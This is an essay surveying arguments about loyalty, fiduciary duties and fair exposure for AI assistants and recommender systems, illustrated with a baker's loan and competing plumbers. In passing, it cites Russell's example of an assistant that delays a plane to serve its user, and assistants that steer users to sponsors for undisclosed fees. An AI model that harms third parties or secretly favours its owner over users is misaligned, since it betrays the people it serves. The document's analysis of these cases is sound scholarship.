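Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, shifted attention from what companies do with data to what their assistants do for users. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent and puts the user's interests first. They argue that designers should remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn the owner money, and prominently disclose any that remain. Users or auditors should also be able to see the system's goals. For a recommender that adds the owner's earnings to its score with a weight $\lambda$, this would mean setting $\lambda$ to zero, or at least publishing it.

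Aguirre and colleagues think a conflict is likely whenever revenue depends on *how* an assistant operates. They would rather the owner earned money from people using it, through a subscription or the price of a phone. This would remove the lender's $600, but an owner that wanted to keep the baker subscribed might still have the assistant praise her business plan when it should warn her about it. Aguirre and colleagues also worry that loyal assistants might be most easily available to people who can afford them.

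### Why the owner owes the duty

One objection to demanding loyalty from a chatbot is that it is a tool, like a hammer, and tools owe nobody anything. Erickson replies that a hammer does not advise people on every part of their lives in a manner designed to build a relationship. Even if a chatbot cannot owe loyalty, the duty can fall on the companies behind it, just as blame falls on them under the permissive view. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) agree that it should, noting that software has no legal personhood and no assets with which to compensate anyone.

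This answers the objection about tools, but it is still unclear why a company that owns an assistant should be a fiduciary when hammer manufacturers are not.

Lange gives the fullest answer. He addresses cases, identified by the philosophers Gabriel and Keeling, in which AI systems advance their developers' interests at the user's expense. His argument starts from three facts about long-term use. The owner has *discretion* over how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, and can change either at any time. Users are *vulnerable* to those decisions because they cannot inspect the assistant's training or check whose interests it serves. They also develop *reliance* over months of use. The baker, for example, has given her assistant her accounts, history and preferences, and would lose much of the benefit if she left.

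A fiduciary has discretion over someone's life and has also given an *undertaking*, which is an express or implied commitment to act in that person's interest, on which the person reasonably relies. Lange points out that discretion alone is not enough. Employers have it over their employees without being their fiduciaries.

Lange argues that owners make this commitment by designing an advisory assistant to be attentive and to show concern for the user's interests, which it does in every conversation. Stating in the terms of service that the assistant does not give advice would not necessarily undo the commitment, because courts typically hold people to such commitments even when the contract disclaims them. If one company trains the model and another runs the assistant, each owes the duties that go with the decisions it controls.

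Lange names three things that strengthen the undertaking: the purpose of the system, how much the user is invited to disclose and how long the relationship is meant to last. Once the undertaking is strong enough to pass the threshold for fiduciary status, all the duties apply, although they demand more of a companion app than of a productivity tool. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months would ordinarily qualify, so the baker's does. A chatbot that a traveller uses once on a flight-booking site might not. Erickson's version could cover the traveller too, because it depends on whether designers have made the system look and sound like an adviser.

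This argument is weakest where it infers a commitment from a caring manner. A car salesman can also be attentive and concerned, but nobody supposes that he has undertaken to act for the buyer. The difference must be that buyers know a salesman's job is to sell, whereas the baker has been using an assistant that looks like a bookkeeper. If so, the duty depends on what users can reasonably believe about an assistant's role. An owner might then escape the duty by presenting the assistant as a salesman from the start, though that would at least be better than letting users mistake it for a bookkeeper.

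### What the duties require

Lange divides fiduciary obligation into four duties, adding good faith and candour to loyalty and care.

Loyalty concerns whose interests the owner's decisions serve. The $600 must not affect which lender the assistant puts first or how warmly it describes the credit union. Lange is not entirely clear about how strict this duty is. In one place he says that the owner may consider commercial factors as long as it does not sacrifice users' interests to them. Elsewhere he says, more strictly, that a conflict of interest is itself a breach, even if it does no harm. If the online lender were the cheapest but the fee had also helped to put it first, the owner would be in breach on the strict reading but perhaps not on the lenient one. The strict reading is closer to the trustee's duty, and it is easier to apply because an auditor would only have to show that the fee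 had influenced the ranking.

The duty of **care** concerns how well informed those decisions are. The owner has to find out whether its advice is any good, for instance by checking how many of the businesses it sent to each lender later defaulted. Lange argues that an owner that could detect a pattern of harm but never looks is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm. The owner also may not design the system so that it cannot find out and then cite users' privacy, unless privacy was its real reason. Lange admits that this duty has a drawback, because an owner that must know more about its users has to watch them more closely. He would have independent reviewers judge what monitoring is reasonable.

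**Candour** requires the owner to tell users what they need to know to protect their interests. The owner must tell the baker about the fee, and a notice she accepted eight months ago is not enough. If the lender started paying in the seventh month, the owner must tell her then. Lange's evidence that undisclosed changes matter comes mostly from companion apps. After one app changed its companions' behaviour without telling users, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose roughly fivefold.

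**Good faith**, the least familiar of the four, concerns the owner's reasons for using its authority. Suppose the owner comes to believe that small businesses borrow too much and announces that the assistant will now discourage loans, even though this will lose the owner money. The owner has no conflict of interest, conceals nothing and may even be right. Lange would still count this as a breach, because the baker signed up for help with her business and did not authorise the owner to impose its own view of how she should run it. He compares the owner to a trustee who invests competently but lets her ideological commitments guide her. Changes that the law requires, or that protect other people, are not breaches if those are the owner's real reasons.

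When the owner has a conflict of interest, Lange applies a three-step rule from fiduciary law. The owner must *eliminate* the conflict if it can. Otherwise, it must *neutralise* the conflict so that the conflict does not shape its judgment. If it can do neither, it must *cease* the activity.

In the baker's case, the owner can refuse the lender's money. If it had a good reason why it couldn't, it could try to stop the payments from influencing the people and software that produce the advice. Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for revenue from those that design what affects users, bringing in independent reviewers, recording the reasons for decisions and making identifiable people answer for them. OpenAI's promise that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers is an attempt at this kind of neutralisation. If the separation failed, the owner would have to stop recommending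 loans.

Erickson's rule is milder. The owner may disclose a conflict, eliminate it or refuse to advise, with refusal reserved for conflicts that are bad enough for the user. So the owner might be able to keep the $600 if it told the baker about the money. For Lange, telling her would satisfy the duty of candour but not the duty of loyalty.

Lange's rule is most radical when there is no sponsor. A human adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can abolish the commission and still offer the advice. But if an assistant's owner trains it on how long people stay or whether they come back, the owner's interest helps shape the assistant's behaviour. Lange has no objection to training on signals that track benefit to users. Satisfaction ratings do this imperfectly, and relying on them is mainly a matter of competence, unless the owner knows they mislead and doesn't fix them because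 that would reduce engagement. Measures of retention or revenue create a conflict in themselves. Lange thinks their effects are hard to separate from the rest of the training with current methods. If so, neutralisation may fail and the owner would have to stop training on them.

That would demand a lot of the industry. The argument also depends most on technical facts at this point, because a company that could show its retention targets had no effect on what its assistant told people would have neutralised the conflict.

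### Who decides what is good for the user

One objection to a duty to serve people's interests is that it lets companies decide what those interests are. Benthall and Shekman distinguish an *obedience* model of loyalty, in which the fiduciary follows instructions, from a *best-interests* model, in which it uses its own judgment on the client's behalf. An email provider follows the second model when it keeps deleted messages for a while in case someone deleted them by accident. Richards and Hartzog favour the best-interests model for online platforms because few users understand the technology well enough to give complete instructions. But a company with more discretion can more easily override people's wishes for their own good.

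In Benthall and Shekman's design procedure, designers first settle the context in which the system will work and identify whose fiduciary it is. They then assess those people's interests, combine the interests where there are many people, align the system with the result (loyalty) and protect against foreseeable errors (care). Assessing interests is the difficult step. A system could infer the baker's interests from what she does, but people often act against their own interests, and researchers have shown that one cannot in general recover someone's goals from irrational behaviour. The system could ask her instead, but answers vary with the wording of the question. Measures of well-being avoid both problems but may have little to do with a loan.

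Even a small assumption about what she wants can decide the advice. Economists represent patience with a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which says how much a dollar next year is worth to someone now. Suppose the online lender would pay out at once, and the baker could make an extra $2,000 by opening sooner. The credit union would take longer but save her $2,800 in interest a year from now. To her, the two advantages are worth

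$$V_{\text{online}}=2000,\qquad V_{\text{credit union}}=2800\,\beta .$$

If her past choices suggest that $\beta=0.6$, the saving is worth only $1,680 to her and she should take the online loan. At $\beta=0.9$ it is worth $2,520 and she should go to the credit union. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary system might keep a person's goals but advise them as if they were more patient than their choices imply. That would help if the baker is merely impulsive, but if she needs to open before a rival does, it would be bad advice, based on the wrong assumption that she is too impatient.

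The law sometimes avoids the problem by setting a standard. Under the prudent investor rule, an American trustee serves beneficiaries by investing as modern financial theory recommends, whatever their tastes. A beneficiary who wanted to sell certain shares for political reasons could not necessarily make the trustee do so. Benthall and Shekman imagine a similar "prudent user rule", under which a court could find a social media company negligent for treating time spent on its app as proof that the app was good for people. Such rules make it easier to hold companies to account, but they do so by ignoring differences between users.

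Erickson answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority. A loyal assistant asked about vaping products could give the information and mention the risks. It would refuse only egregious requests, though Erickson leaves the exact line open. For the loan, this approach seems clearly better than choosing a $\beta$ for the baker. The assistant can tell her that one lender is faster and the other cheaper, give her the figures and let her decide.

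Lange's duty of good faith gives users further protection, but only after they have signed up. Under this duty, an owner may still build an assistant that lectures people about debt from the first day, since those who choose it have accepted it as it is. The duty therefore doesn't protect someone who can find only assistants that lecture.

The objection has less force against the ban on self-dealing. Aguirre and colleagues distinguish cases in which it is hard to say what would serve the user from plain disloyalty, such as a worse recommendation that earns the owner a kickback. We can object to the kickback without a theory of welfare, because the owner's $600 serves neither what the baker wants nor what is good for her.

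### Proposals for legislation

Lange writes about what owners should do within their own organisations and does not propose a legal remedy. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to legislate on AI *agents*, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel or paying a bill. They doubt that American courts would otherwise impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind these agents. Under the common law, an agency relationship requires the client to control the agent's actions directly, and users do not control the companies in this way.

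Their proposal would impose four requirements if the baker told her assistant to arrange the loan. The companies behind the assistant would have to disclose the lender's fee. They could not let the assistant steer her to a commercial partner in a way that materially undermined her interests. They could use what they learned from her accounts only to carry out her instructions, unless she gave informed consent to another use. The assistant would need her explicit approval before committing her to a high-stakes step such as signing the loan.

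Genasci Smith and colleagues model the scope of the duty on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Their proposed duty would apply only while an agent acts with authority that the user has delegated, and would start in sectors such as health care and finance, where professionals already have such duties. These limits make the proposal easier to pass and enforce, but they may leave a large gap. If the assistant merely recommends the online lender and the baker fills in the form herself, she has probably not delegated any authority, although the recommendation could cost her just as much.

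Users would also struggle to enforce the duty themselves. They cannot see the cheaper hotel that an agent passed over, and few would sue over the difference in price. So Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and want agents to carry credentials that show who is responsible for them.

American legislation had made little progress by August 2026. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, proposed in June, would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm the user, but it was still a discussion draft. The European Union's Data Governance Act already imposes fiduciary duties, but only on *data intermediaries*, companies that help people control how others use their personal data.

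### Loyalty to one person and the interests of others

An assistant can also be too loyal. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a man has promised to have dinner with the secretary-general on the same evening as his twentieth anniversary dinner with his wife. His assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's own regard for other people, and that designers should set a minimum weight for others' interests and some hard ethical limits. They concede that copying the user's values does not restrain a user whose values are bad. The minimum weight would help, but designers cannot determine how large it should be by appealing to loyalty to the user.

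The same difficulty arises when everyone affected uses the same assistant. Suppose the credit union can take on only 20 more businesses this year and 200 users ask where to borrow. Advice that is loyal to each user considered alone sends all 200 to the credit union, and 180 of them waste an application. Benthall and Shekman look to the *duty of impartiality*, which binds trustees whose beneficiaries want different things. A trustee need not treat beneficiaries equally, but may not let self-interest or favouritism affect how it balances their interests. An owner under this duty could not reserve the 20 places for its best-paying subscribers. It would still have to choose between the businesses that need the money most, those most likely to repay and those that asked first. In Lange's account, an owner owes duties to each user individually, and he leaves conflicts between users' interests to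 later work.

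## The view that recommendations should be shared fairly among everyone affected

Some writers think that when an automated persuader hands out something scarce, such as the top place on a list, its owner must answer to the people who receive it or go without, as well as to the customer who asked. If a loyal adviser sends every customer to a plumber who scores 0.91 and none to a rival who scores 0.90, it wrongs no customer, because each gets the best name available, but these writers think the second plumber still has a complaint.

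This view denies only that a tiny gain to the user always outweighs a large loss to someone else. A customer's flooded kitchen can still matter more than a plumber's wish for work.

### The fair treatment of claims

The most general argument for this view comes from Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, and Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They criticise two popular aims for AI systems: doing what people intend, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both aims provide too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and give too little weight to the need to justify a system to the people it influences. They propose that AI systems should follow principles produced by a fair process.

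Their chapter in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) identifies four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant serves its user properly, they suggest, when it benefits the user at the user's request and in the way the user expects. But it should be "loyal but not too loyal", and they call a system misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours one party at another's expense. Four of the combinations they list matter for recommendations, and examples are easy to imagine:

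- **The developer over the user.** An assistant steers a borrower to an expensive lender that pays a fee.
- **The developer over society.** A travel site buries the hotels that refuse to pay for promotion.
- **The user over society.** An assistant grabs every free appointment at a clinic for its user to choose from, while people without assistants wait on the phone.
- **Society over the user.** A city makes a recommender send people to bad plumbers in order to spread the work.

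The developer's own interests get less protection. Gabriel and Keeling say that if strong privacy rules please users but make a product unprofitable, the product may be well aligned but not commercially viable.

Much then depends on what counts as disproportionate. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had already argued that because people disagree so widely about morality, theorists should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse, rather than try to build AI on the "true" ones. Gabriel and Keeling suggest several ways to find fair principles, including public deliberation and hypothetical choices such as Rawls's veil of ignorance. According to *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, one advantage of general principles is that the public can examine them more easily than a huge dataset of individual decisions. Gabriel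 and Keeling add that some claims are rights, which nobody should weigh against other people's gains. An assistant should not reveal a stranger's medical history even if its user would benefit more than the stranger would suffer.

This account explains why the second plumber has grounds to complain, and it also protects customers from an owner that goes too far in helping him. But it does not determine how many customers he should get. Few towns will hold an assembly to decide that, so an owner needs a rule to use in the meantime.

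### Recommenders with several parties to serve

Computer scientists have proposed many such rules. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) traces research on *multistakeholder* recommendation to papers published in 2017, including one by Robin Burke, who also co-authored the 2025 paper. Researchers in this field consider the interests of providers, such as musicians and authors, alongside those of users and the owner. They also consider the interests of *subjects*, the people an item is about. For example, a family in a news story has an interest in how widely a site promotes the story, even if they never visit the site.

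A conflict can arise without any sponsor. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, describe a music service that promotes already popular songs to get people to use it as much as possible. This makes those songs even more popular and makes it harder for lesser-known artists to reach listeners.

It is less obvious that every artist has a moral claim to be heard. Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not state the moral claim behind their measure of fairness. Many gave no indication that anyone outside computer science was debating the question they studied, such as whether it is fair to recommend niche films. Job recommendation is different because people publicly debate discrimination in hiring.

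The strength of a provider's claim probably depends on how much he stands to lose and whether he can reach customers another way. A plumber who gets nine-tenths of his work through one app has a much stronger claim on its owner than a novelist has on a bookshop that doesn't stock her. When an app becomes the main way to reach customers, its owner also takes on some of the responsibility that comes with deciding who earns a living.

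### How a place on the list becomes exposure

The standard mathematical treatment is *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018). Singh and Joachims start from the fact that people look mostly at the top of a list. They model the exposure of the item at rank $r$ with a curve that researchers had long used to evaluate search engines:

$$v(r)=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r)}$$

The first six places get exposures of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36.

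In an example adapted from theirs, a website ranks six job applicants for employers. The *relevance* of an applicant is the share of employers making that search who would find the applicant suitable. Three men, group A, have relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. Three women, group B, have 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. If the site ranks everyone by relevance, the men take the first three places, and the mean exposure of each group is

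$$\bar v_A=\frac{1+0.631+0.5}{3}=0.710,\qquad \bar v_B=\frac{0.431+0.387+0.356}{3}=0.391 .$$

The women get 45% less exposure, although their average relevance is less than 4% lower (0.78 against 0.81).

No single list can correct this, since somebody has to come first. Singh and Joachims therefore use a lottery over lists. Suppose the site shows group A first in a share $p$ of searches and group B first in the rest. To make exposure proportional to relevance, it needs

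$$\frac{0.710\,p+0.391\,(1-p)}{0.391\,p+0.710\,(1-p)}=\frac{0.81}{0.78},$$

which gives $p\approx 0.533$. Mean exposure is then 0.561 for group A and 0.540 for group B.

Employers lose a little, because they sometimes see slightly less suitable people first. To measure the loss, multiply each applicant's relevance by their exposure and add up the results. This *discounted relevance* is 2.647 with group A first and 2.619 with group B first, so the lottery yields

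$$0.533\times 2.647+0.467\times 2.619=2.634 .$$

That is a drop of about 0.5%. The site can reduce the loss to 0.39% by alternating men and women within each list, starting with a man in 57% of searches and with a woman in the rest. Exposure is still proportional to relevance.

For much longer lists, a computer can find the fair lottery that loses the least relevance. Singh and Joachims's method fills in a table with the probability that each applicant appears in each place, choosing the probabilities that give employers the most discounted relevance while satisfying the fairness rule. It then breaks the table down into a lottery over ordinary rankings, which never needs more than 26 rankings for six applicants. The site can tie the draw to the employer's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same list.

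A rule about groups does not solve the original problem for individuals. Under the lottery between the two blocks, the first man still gets about 70% more exposure than the third, though he is only 2.5% more relevant. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this and note that their method also allows groups of one.

The results also depend on the attention curve. Researchers still use the logarithmic one, for example in *What's in a Query* (2025), but attention may fall much faster. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) tried a curve on which each place gets half the attention of the one above and nobody looks past the fifth. They report that it closely matches earlier observations of how people read rankings. On that curve, exposure among the same six applicants is far more unequal, with the men getting over nine times as much as the women. A lottery to decide which block goes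 first could still make exposure proportional, but it would make the ranking about 1.5% less useful to employers.

*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that an item that looks different from its neighbours attracts more attention than its rank alone would predict. So an owner that divides the top places evenly among providers but puts a gold badge on one of them still gives that provider more exposure.

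### Rival standards of fairness

Proportional exposure is only one possible rule, and the job example makes its drawbacks look small because the applicants are so alike. Suppose instead that 6,600 customers ask an assistant for a plumber over a year, and it gives each of them one name. The city has three plumbers, who would satisfy 90%, 60% and 30% of customers. The table shows how many customers each plumber would get under five rules.

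| Rule | Customers sent to the 90%, 60% and 30% plumbers | Customers satisfied | Moral idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match only | 6,600 / 0 / 0 | 90% | The user comes first |
| Guaranteed minimum of a tenth each | 5,280 / 660 / 660 | 81% | Everyone should have enough |
| Proportional exposure | 3,300 / 2,200 / 1,100 | 70% | Rewards should match merit or strength of claim |
| Equal exposure | 2,200 / 2,200 / 2,200 | 60% | Everyone has equal standing |
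| Priority to the worst off, measured by satisfied customers | 1,200 / 1,800 / 3,600 | 49% | Those with least have the strongest claim |

Here fairness is expensive. Under proportional exposure, a fifth of all customers end up dissatisfied who would have been happy with the best plumber.

**Proportional exposure** rests on the idea that people should benefit in proportion to what they contribute. Biega and colleagues call this *equity*, a term from economics and psychology. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, gives another argument for it. Fairness, on this view, requires us to respect claims in proportion to their strength, so AI systems need some randomness to give weaker claims a chance. This is more urgent when every employer uses the same software that always picks the top candidate, because the runner-up can't get a different result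 by applying elsewhere.

Both arguments depend on the assumption that relevance measures what a provider deserves. A plumber's skill is a reason for customers to choose him, but it is less clear that they owe him anything for it. The rule also favours strong providers more than it seems to. If people choose an item they see with a probability equal to its relevance, as Singh and Joachims assume for clicks, then sales depend on exposure times relevance. Under proportional exposure, the best plumber in the table gets 1.5 times as many customers as the second but satisfies 2.25 times as many.

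**Equal exposure** makes most sense when nobody should be ranking the items at all. Biega and colleagues give the example of a website that lists the candidates in an election. For the six job applicants, equal exposure reduces discounted relevance by only 0.42%. But the rule ignores relevance, and Singh and Joachims point out that if group B's relevances fell to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would place an unsuitable applicant in every second position. Discounted relevance would then fall by about 21%. Proportional exposure would be impossible, because group A would need 40 times as much exposure as group B, and even ranking all its members first gives it only 1.8 times as much.

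A **guaranteed minimum** is the easiest rule to defend on behalf of people who depend on a platform for their income. Biega and colleagues worry that a ride-hailing app that concentrates work on some drivers could lead to the "economic starvation" of others. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) lists a more formal version based on the *maximin share*, the most that someone could be sure of getting if they divided the goods into portions and everyone else chose first. Users lose less under a minimum than under the other ways of sharing in the table, but it cannot support an unlimited number of people. For example, an owner that guarantees each plumber a tenth of the work can support at most ten plumbers.

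**Priority to the worst off** comes from Rawls, who thought that inequalities in society's basic institutions are unjust unless they benefit the people with least. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argues that justice requires particular attention to how AI systems affect the worst-off members of society. The principle gives odd results in a single market. If we measure how well off plumbers are by their exposure, the principle just requires equal exposure. If we measure it by satisfied customers, we have to send more than half the city to the plumber who disappoints 70% of customers. The worst-off person may well be a customer with no money and no hot water, not a plumber. The principle is more convincing for society as a whole, where it could justify retraining the third plumber at public expense.

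None of these rules is right in every case, and Singh and Joachims don't claim that one is. They think a library book has little right to a reader's attention and a job applicant has much more. For plumbers, the best rule is probably a mixture, in which the owner rotates those who are about equally good and doesn't recommend the bad ones.

### Fairness over time

An owner can apply that mixture over a series of recommendations. Biega and colleagues add up the attention each provider has received so far and compare it with the relevance the provider has accumulated. With $A_i$ for the total attention that provider $i$ has received and $R_i$ for its total relevance, both scaled so that they are comparable, they define the unfairness of the whole series as

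$$\sum_i \lvert A_i-R_i\rvert .$$

Before each new ranking, the system looks for the order that minimizes this sum. Providers who have received less attention than their relevance warrants move up. The owner also sets the minimum quality of the new ranking as a fraction $\theta$, between 0 and 1, of the best ranking's quality. At $\theta=1$ the system may swap only items with identical scores, and at $\theta=0$ it may use any order.

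With this threshold $\theta$ set at 0.8, the system could never send a customer to the plumber who satisfies 30% of people when one who satisfies 90% is free. It could still alternate between two plumbers who score 0.91 and 0.90. If customers call only the first plumber listed, proportional sharing gives the better plumber 503 of every thousand calls and the other 497, and the average chance that a customer is satisfied falls from 91% to about 90.5%.

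Biega and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. Ranking by rating alone made unfairness grow steadily, because the same hosts lost out every time. Reordering worked best where many hosts had the same or nearly the same rating, as was common on Airbnb. It could not improve on the ordinary ranking with $\theta$ at 0.5 or above in an artificial dataset where relevance fell exponentially and only the top place received any attention. The method also took longer to reduce unfairness when providers seldom appeared, as in data from a question-and-answer site where each author came up in relatively few searches.

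That delay matters because a new plumber who would get his fair share of recommendations over five years may go out of business in the first. Biega and colleagues also leave open whether the provider is the company or the individual listing. Counting attention by company gives bigger companies more exposure, and the researchers say that whether this is fair is a matter of policy.

### When an assistant names only a few options

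Chatbots make exposure scarcer. A page of search results may show twenty plumbers, while an assistant that answers in a sentence or two may name only one. Biega and colleagues studied this case in 2018 with Uber in mind, because the app showed riders only the best match by default. If an assistant names only two plumbers, redesigning the page won't help the one ranked third. He can get exposure only if the assistant gives other people different answers.

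Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, describe a platform that uses AI to recommend things as spending a scarce "exposure budget". They analyse recommenders that predict a user's next choice from their previous ones using the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They show mathematically that such a system can turn small differences in how often items appear in its data into disproportionately large differences in exposure. When users accept the suggestions and the company retrains the system on what they chose, those choices partly reflect the system's own earlier advice, and less popular options can disappear first.

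A calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that each provider's exposure is proportional to the square of their past share of sales, a rule chosen only for illustration, and that sales are proportional to exposure. Of two equally good plumbers, one happens to start with 55% of the work. His share rises to 60% after one round of retraining, then to 69%, 83% and 96% over the next three, although neither plumber has become better or worse and nobody has paid for promotion.

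Han and colleagues' results are theoretical and do not show how strong these effects are in any particular shopping assistant. Still, they give owners a reason to track how concentrated their assistants' recommendations are becoming. Users are unlikely to notice the concentration because each sees only one reasonable answer.

Exposure is also a cruder measure for a chatbot than for a list, because wording can sway users more than position, as it did in the e-book experiment. An assistant could name two plumbers equally often and still put one at a disadvantage by calling him "another option" every time. Formulas based on rank can't compare descriptions, so a fair owner would need to do that as well as count the mentions.

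### Biased scores

Errors in the relevance scores affect every rule that depends on relevance. Singh and Joachims assume for simplicity that the scores are correct, but they note in passing that a gap of 0.03 between men and women could come from 3% of employers being prejudiced. If so, the women in the example are as suitable as the men. Proportional exposure would still give the men slightly more exposure, and the owner could describe the result as fair.

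The error is small here because the gap is small, and a larger bias would produce a larger error. Deldjoo and colleagues describe several ways such bias can arise, for instance when the training data come from an unrepresentative sample or reflect past discrimination. Hiding people's sex or race from the system doesn't solve the problem, because other facts about them, such as their grades, may also reflect that discrimination.

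Biega and colleagues recommend equal attention where an owner suspects bias and cannot confidently correct for it. That is reasonable for applicants who have all passed a basic test of competence, but harsh on users when real differences in quality are large. Sharing recommendations can also correct mistaken scores. If a system never recommends the second plumber, it collects no feedback from his customers to show whether his low score is right. A lottery among close candidates would provide some of this feedback, which partly makes up for the lottery's drawbacks.

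### Who pays for fairness to providers

A defender of loyalty will object that sharing recommendations fairly leaves the user worse off. The customer asked for the best plumber, and the owner gave her the second best in order to be fair to a stranger. If she had wanted to support struggling tradesmen, she could have said so. Averages understate the harm, since an average loss of 0.5% across all employers may include one who hired the wrong person.

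The objection is strong when the system knows that one option is much better than another. A patient should not get a worse surgeon just to even out surgeons' workloads. But the objection is weak when the difference is smaller than the likely error in the scores. If the system's owner cannot tell whether an option scored 0.91 is really better than one scored 0.90, choosing between them at random does not betray the customer. Even a strict fiduciary could accept a lottery between options that are equally good as far as anyone knows.

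Wang and colleagues add that users may gain in the long run, because providers who get no exposure tend to leave, and the platform then has less to offer people with unusual tastes. This argument is sound but limited. It makes fairness to providers depend on its usefulness to users, so it gives no reason to protect a plumber whom the city could easily replace.

The owner could also bear some of the loss, for example by giving up sponsored places, which harm both users and the providers who can't afford them. If a ranking puts a profitable item with a fit of 0.8 above one with a fit of 0.9, the user loses 11% in fit. An owner that accepts user losses of that size for its own benefit cannot plausibly refuse to share exposure on the grounds that users might lose half a per cent.

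### Is a fair recommender manipulative?

Some users dislike the idea of a system adjusting their recommendations for other people's sake. Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, interviewed 30 students at an American university about recommenders that give more exposure to neglected providers. As an example, they asked the students to imagine that Kiva, a site where people lend small sums to borrowers who lack access to ordinary credit, recommended borrowers partly on the basis of fairness.

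Very few of the students had ever thought about fairness to providers, but after a short discussion many said it mattered to them. Some worried about being steered, and one called fairness-aware recommendation "manipulative in some sort of way". This student wanted a short explanation of what the system had changed, followed by the whole list with nothing singled out. Several others wanted to choose between fair and purely personal recommendations. The students were aged 18 to 32, and half studied computing or a related subject, so the interviews show what kinds of objection people raise but not how common each one is.

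The student has a point. If a page is labelled "recommended for you" but the owner has moved some borrowers up for other reasons, users are misled about why they are seeing those names. That is manipulation on the trickery account, however good the cause. It is also easy to fix by telling users the rule. Passengers at a taxi rank take the first cab in the queue and don't feel manipulated, because they can all see the rule. An assistant could likewise say that it has found three equally good plumbers and is naming one at random.

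Letting users switch fairness off is harder to reconcile with its purpose. In the job example, the site has to show group B, the women, first in about 47% of searches to make exposure proportional. If only 30% of employers accept shared rankings, the women's mean exposure reaches 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the men, even if every employer who accepts sees the women first. The employers who opt out may also be the ones whose prejudice lowered the women's scores. An opt-out therefore seems right for a site like Kiva, where lenders give money to a cause they have chosen, but wrong where it would let people avoid a safeguard against discrimination.

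Even when a rule is disclosed, users and providers may have had no part in choosing it. According to Ekstrand and colleagues, companies' recommender designers usually think of a change, test it on old data, perhaps show it to a few people and then measure how users respond. Users can react to the design, but they seldom help decide what it is for. Ekstrand and colleagues want users, providers and others affected to become full co-designers who help set the goals and judge the results. This would bring recommenders closer to the fair process that Gabriel and Keeling have in mind. It would also be slow, and established sellers could more easily send someone to the meetings than a plumber who works alone. The owner could also keep the old ranking regardless of the outcome, unless it had bound itself to accept it.

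## The view that the main wrong is the power automated persuasion gives its owners

On the fourth view, the main wrong is that automated persuasion lets a few owners influence millions of people while answering to hardly any of them. Suppose a company's assistant satisfies the earlier critics by being honest about sponsors, putting each customer's interests first and rotating its recommendations among equally good plumbers. The company would still decide which tradesmen a whole city hears about, and it could change its mind next month without asking anyone. Judging recommendations one at a time misses this power, because no single recommendation reveals it.

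### Looking at the whole system

*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar 2021) gives this view its fullest defence. It defines automated influence as the use of AI to collect, combine and analyse people's data and then deliver targeted interventions meant to shape their behaviour. These interventions may serve the user's own aims, someone else's or, most often, both. The definition covers search engines and news feeds as well as advertisements.

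Benn and Lazar distinguish two kinds of criticism. An *interactional* criticism concerns whether anyone, in dealings between particular people or companies, has violated an individual's claim, such as a claim not to be deceived. A *structural* criticism concerns the combined effect of millions of such dealings, including who ends up with power and knowledge. They argue that the usual complaints about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are weaker than people suppose as interactional criticisms and stronger as structural ones. They set aside plain fraud, which everyone already condemns.

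Benn and Lazar doubt that a music service would wrong a listener on privacy grounds merely by inferring his sexuality from songs and podcasts that reveal nothing on their own. The listening record is about him, but he and the service produced it together, so the service has some claim to it too. Benn and Lazar also see nothing wrong in drawing a sound conclusion from properly obtained facts, although acting on the conclusion may be wrong.

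A user's consent cannot settle the matter either, because the value of refusing depends on what everyone else does. A company may need data from only a fifth of its users to train a reliable model. Once that many have agreed to share, someone who refuses gains almost nothing, since the company can use the model to make inferences about him from the little he cannot avoid revealing, such as details of his browser. His only real alternative is to stop using the service, and most people cannot reasonably give up the internet.

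Benn and Lazar object mainly to the incentive this creates. Any data might improve a prediction, so companies have a reason to record everything, and eventually somebody could observe nearly all of a person's life. Benn and Lazar mention the Uber founder's "party trick" of turning on "God View", a display that showed where everyone using an Uber was. In their view, people who can watch others in this way are not the equals of those they watch, even if they never misuse what they see.

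The complaint about exploitation also changes when users are considered as a group. One person's data is worth almost nothing, so a single user who gets free email in exchange for it has hardly been cheated. Benn and Lazar compare users to people who each own one piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, with many duplicates of every piece. A collector who buys a full set and pays to assemble it has not obviously exploited any individual seller, but the sellers could have demanded much more as a group. Benn and Lazar think that users bargaining together would want a say over the "means of prediction", the data and models that companies use to predict behavior. Users had no such say during the COVID-19 pandemic, they point out, so executives at Apple and Google could decide how to weigh privacy against public health.

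### Small effects on many people

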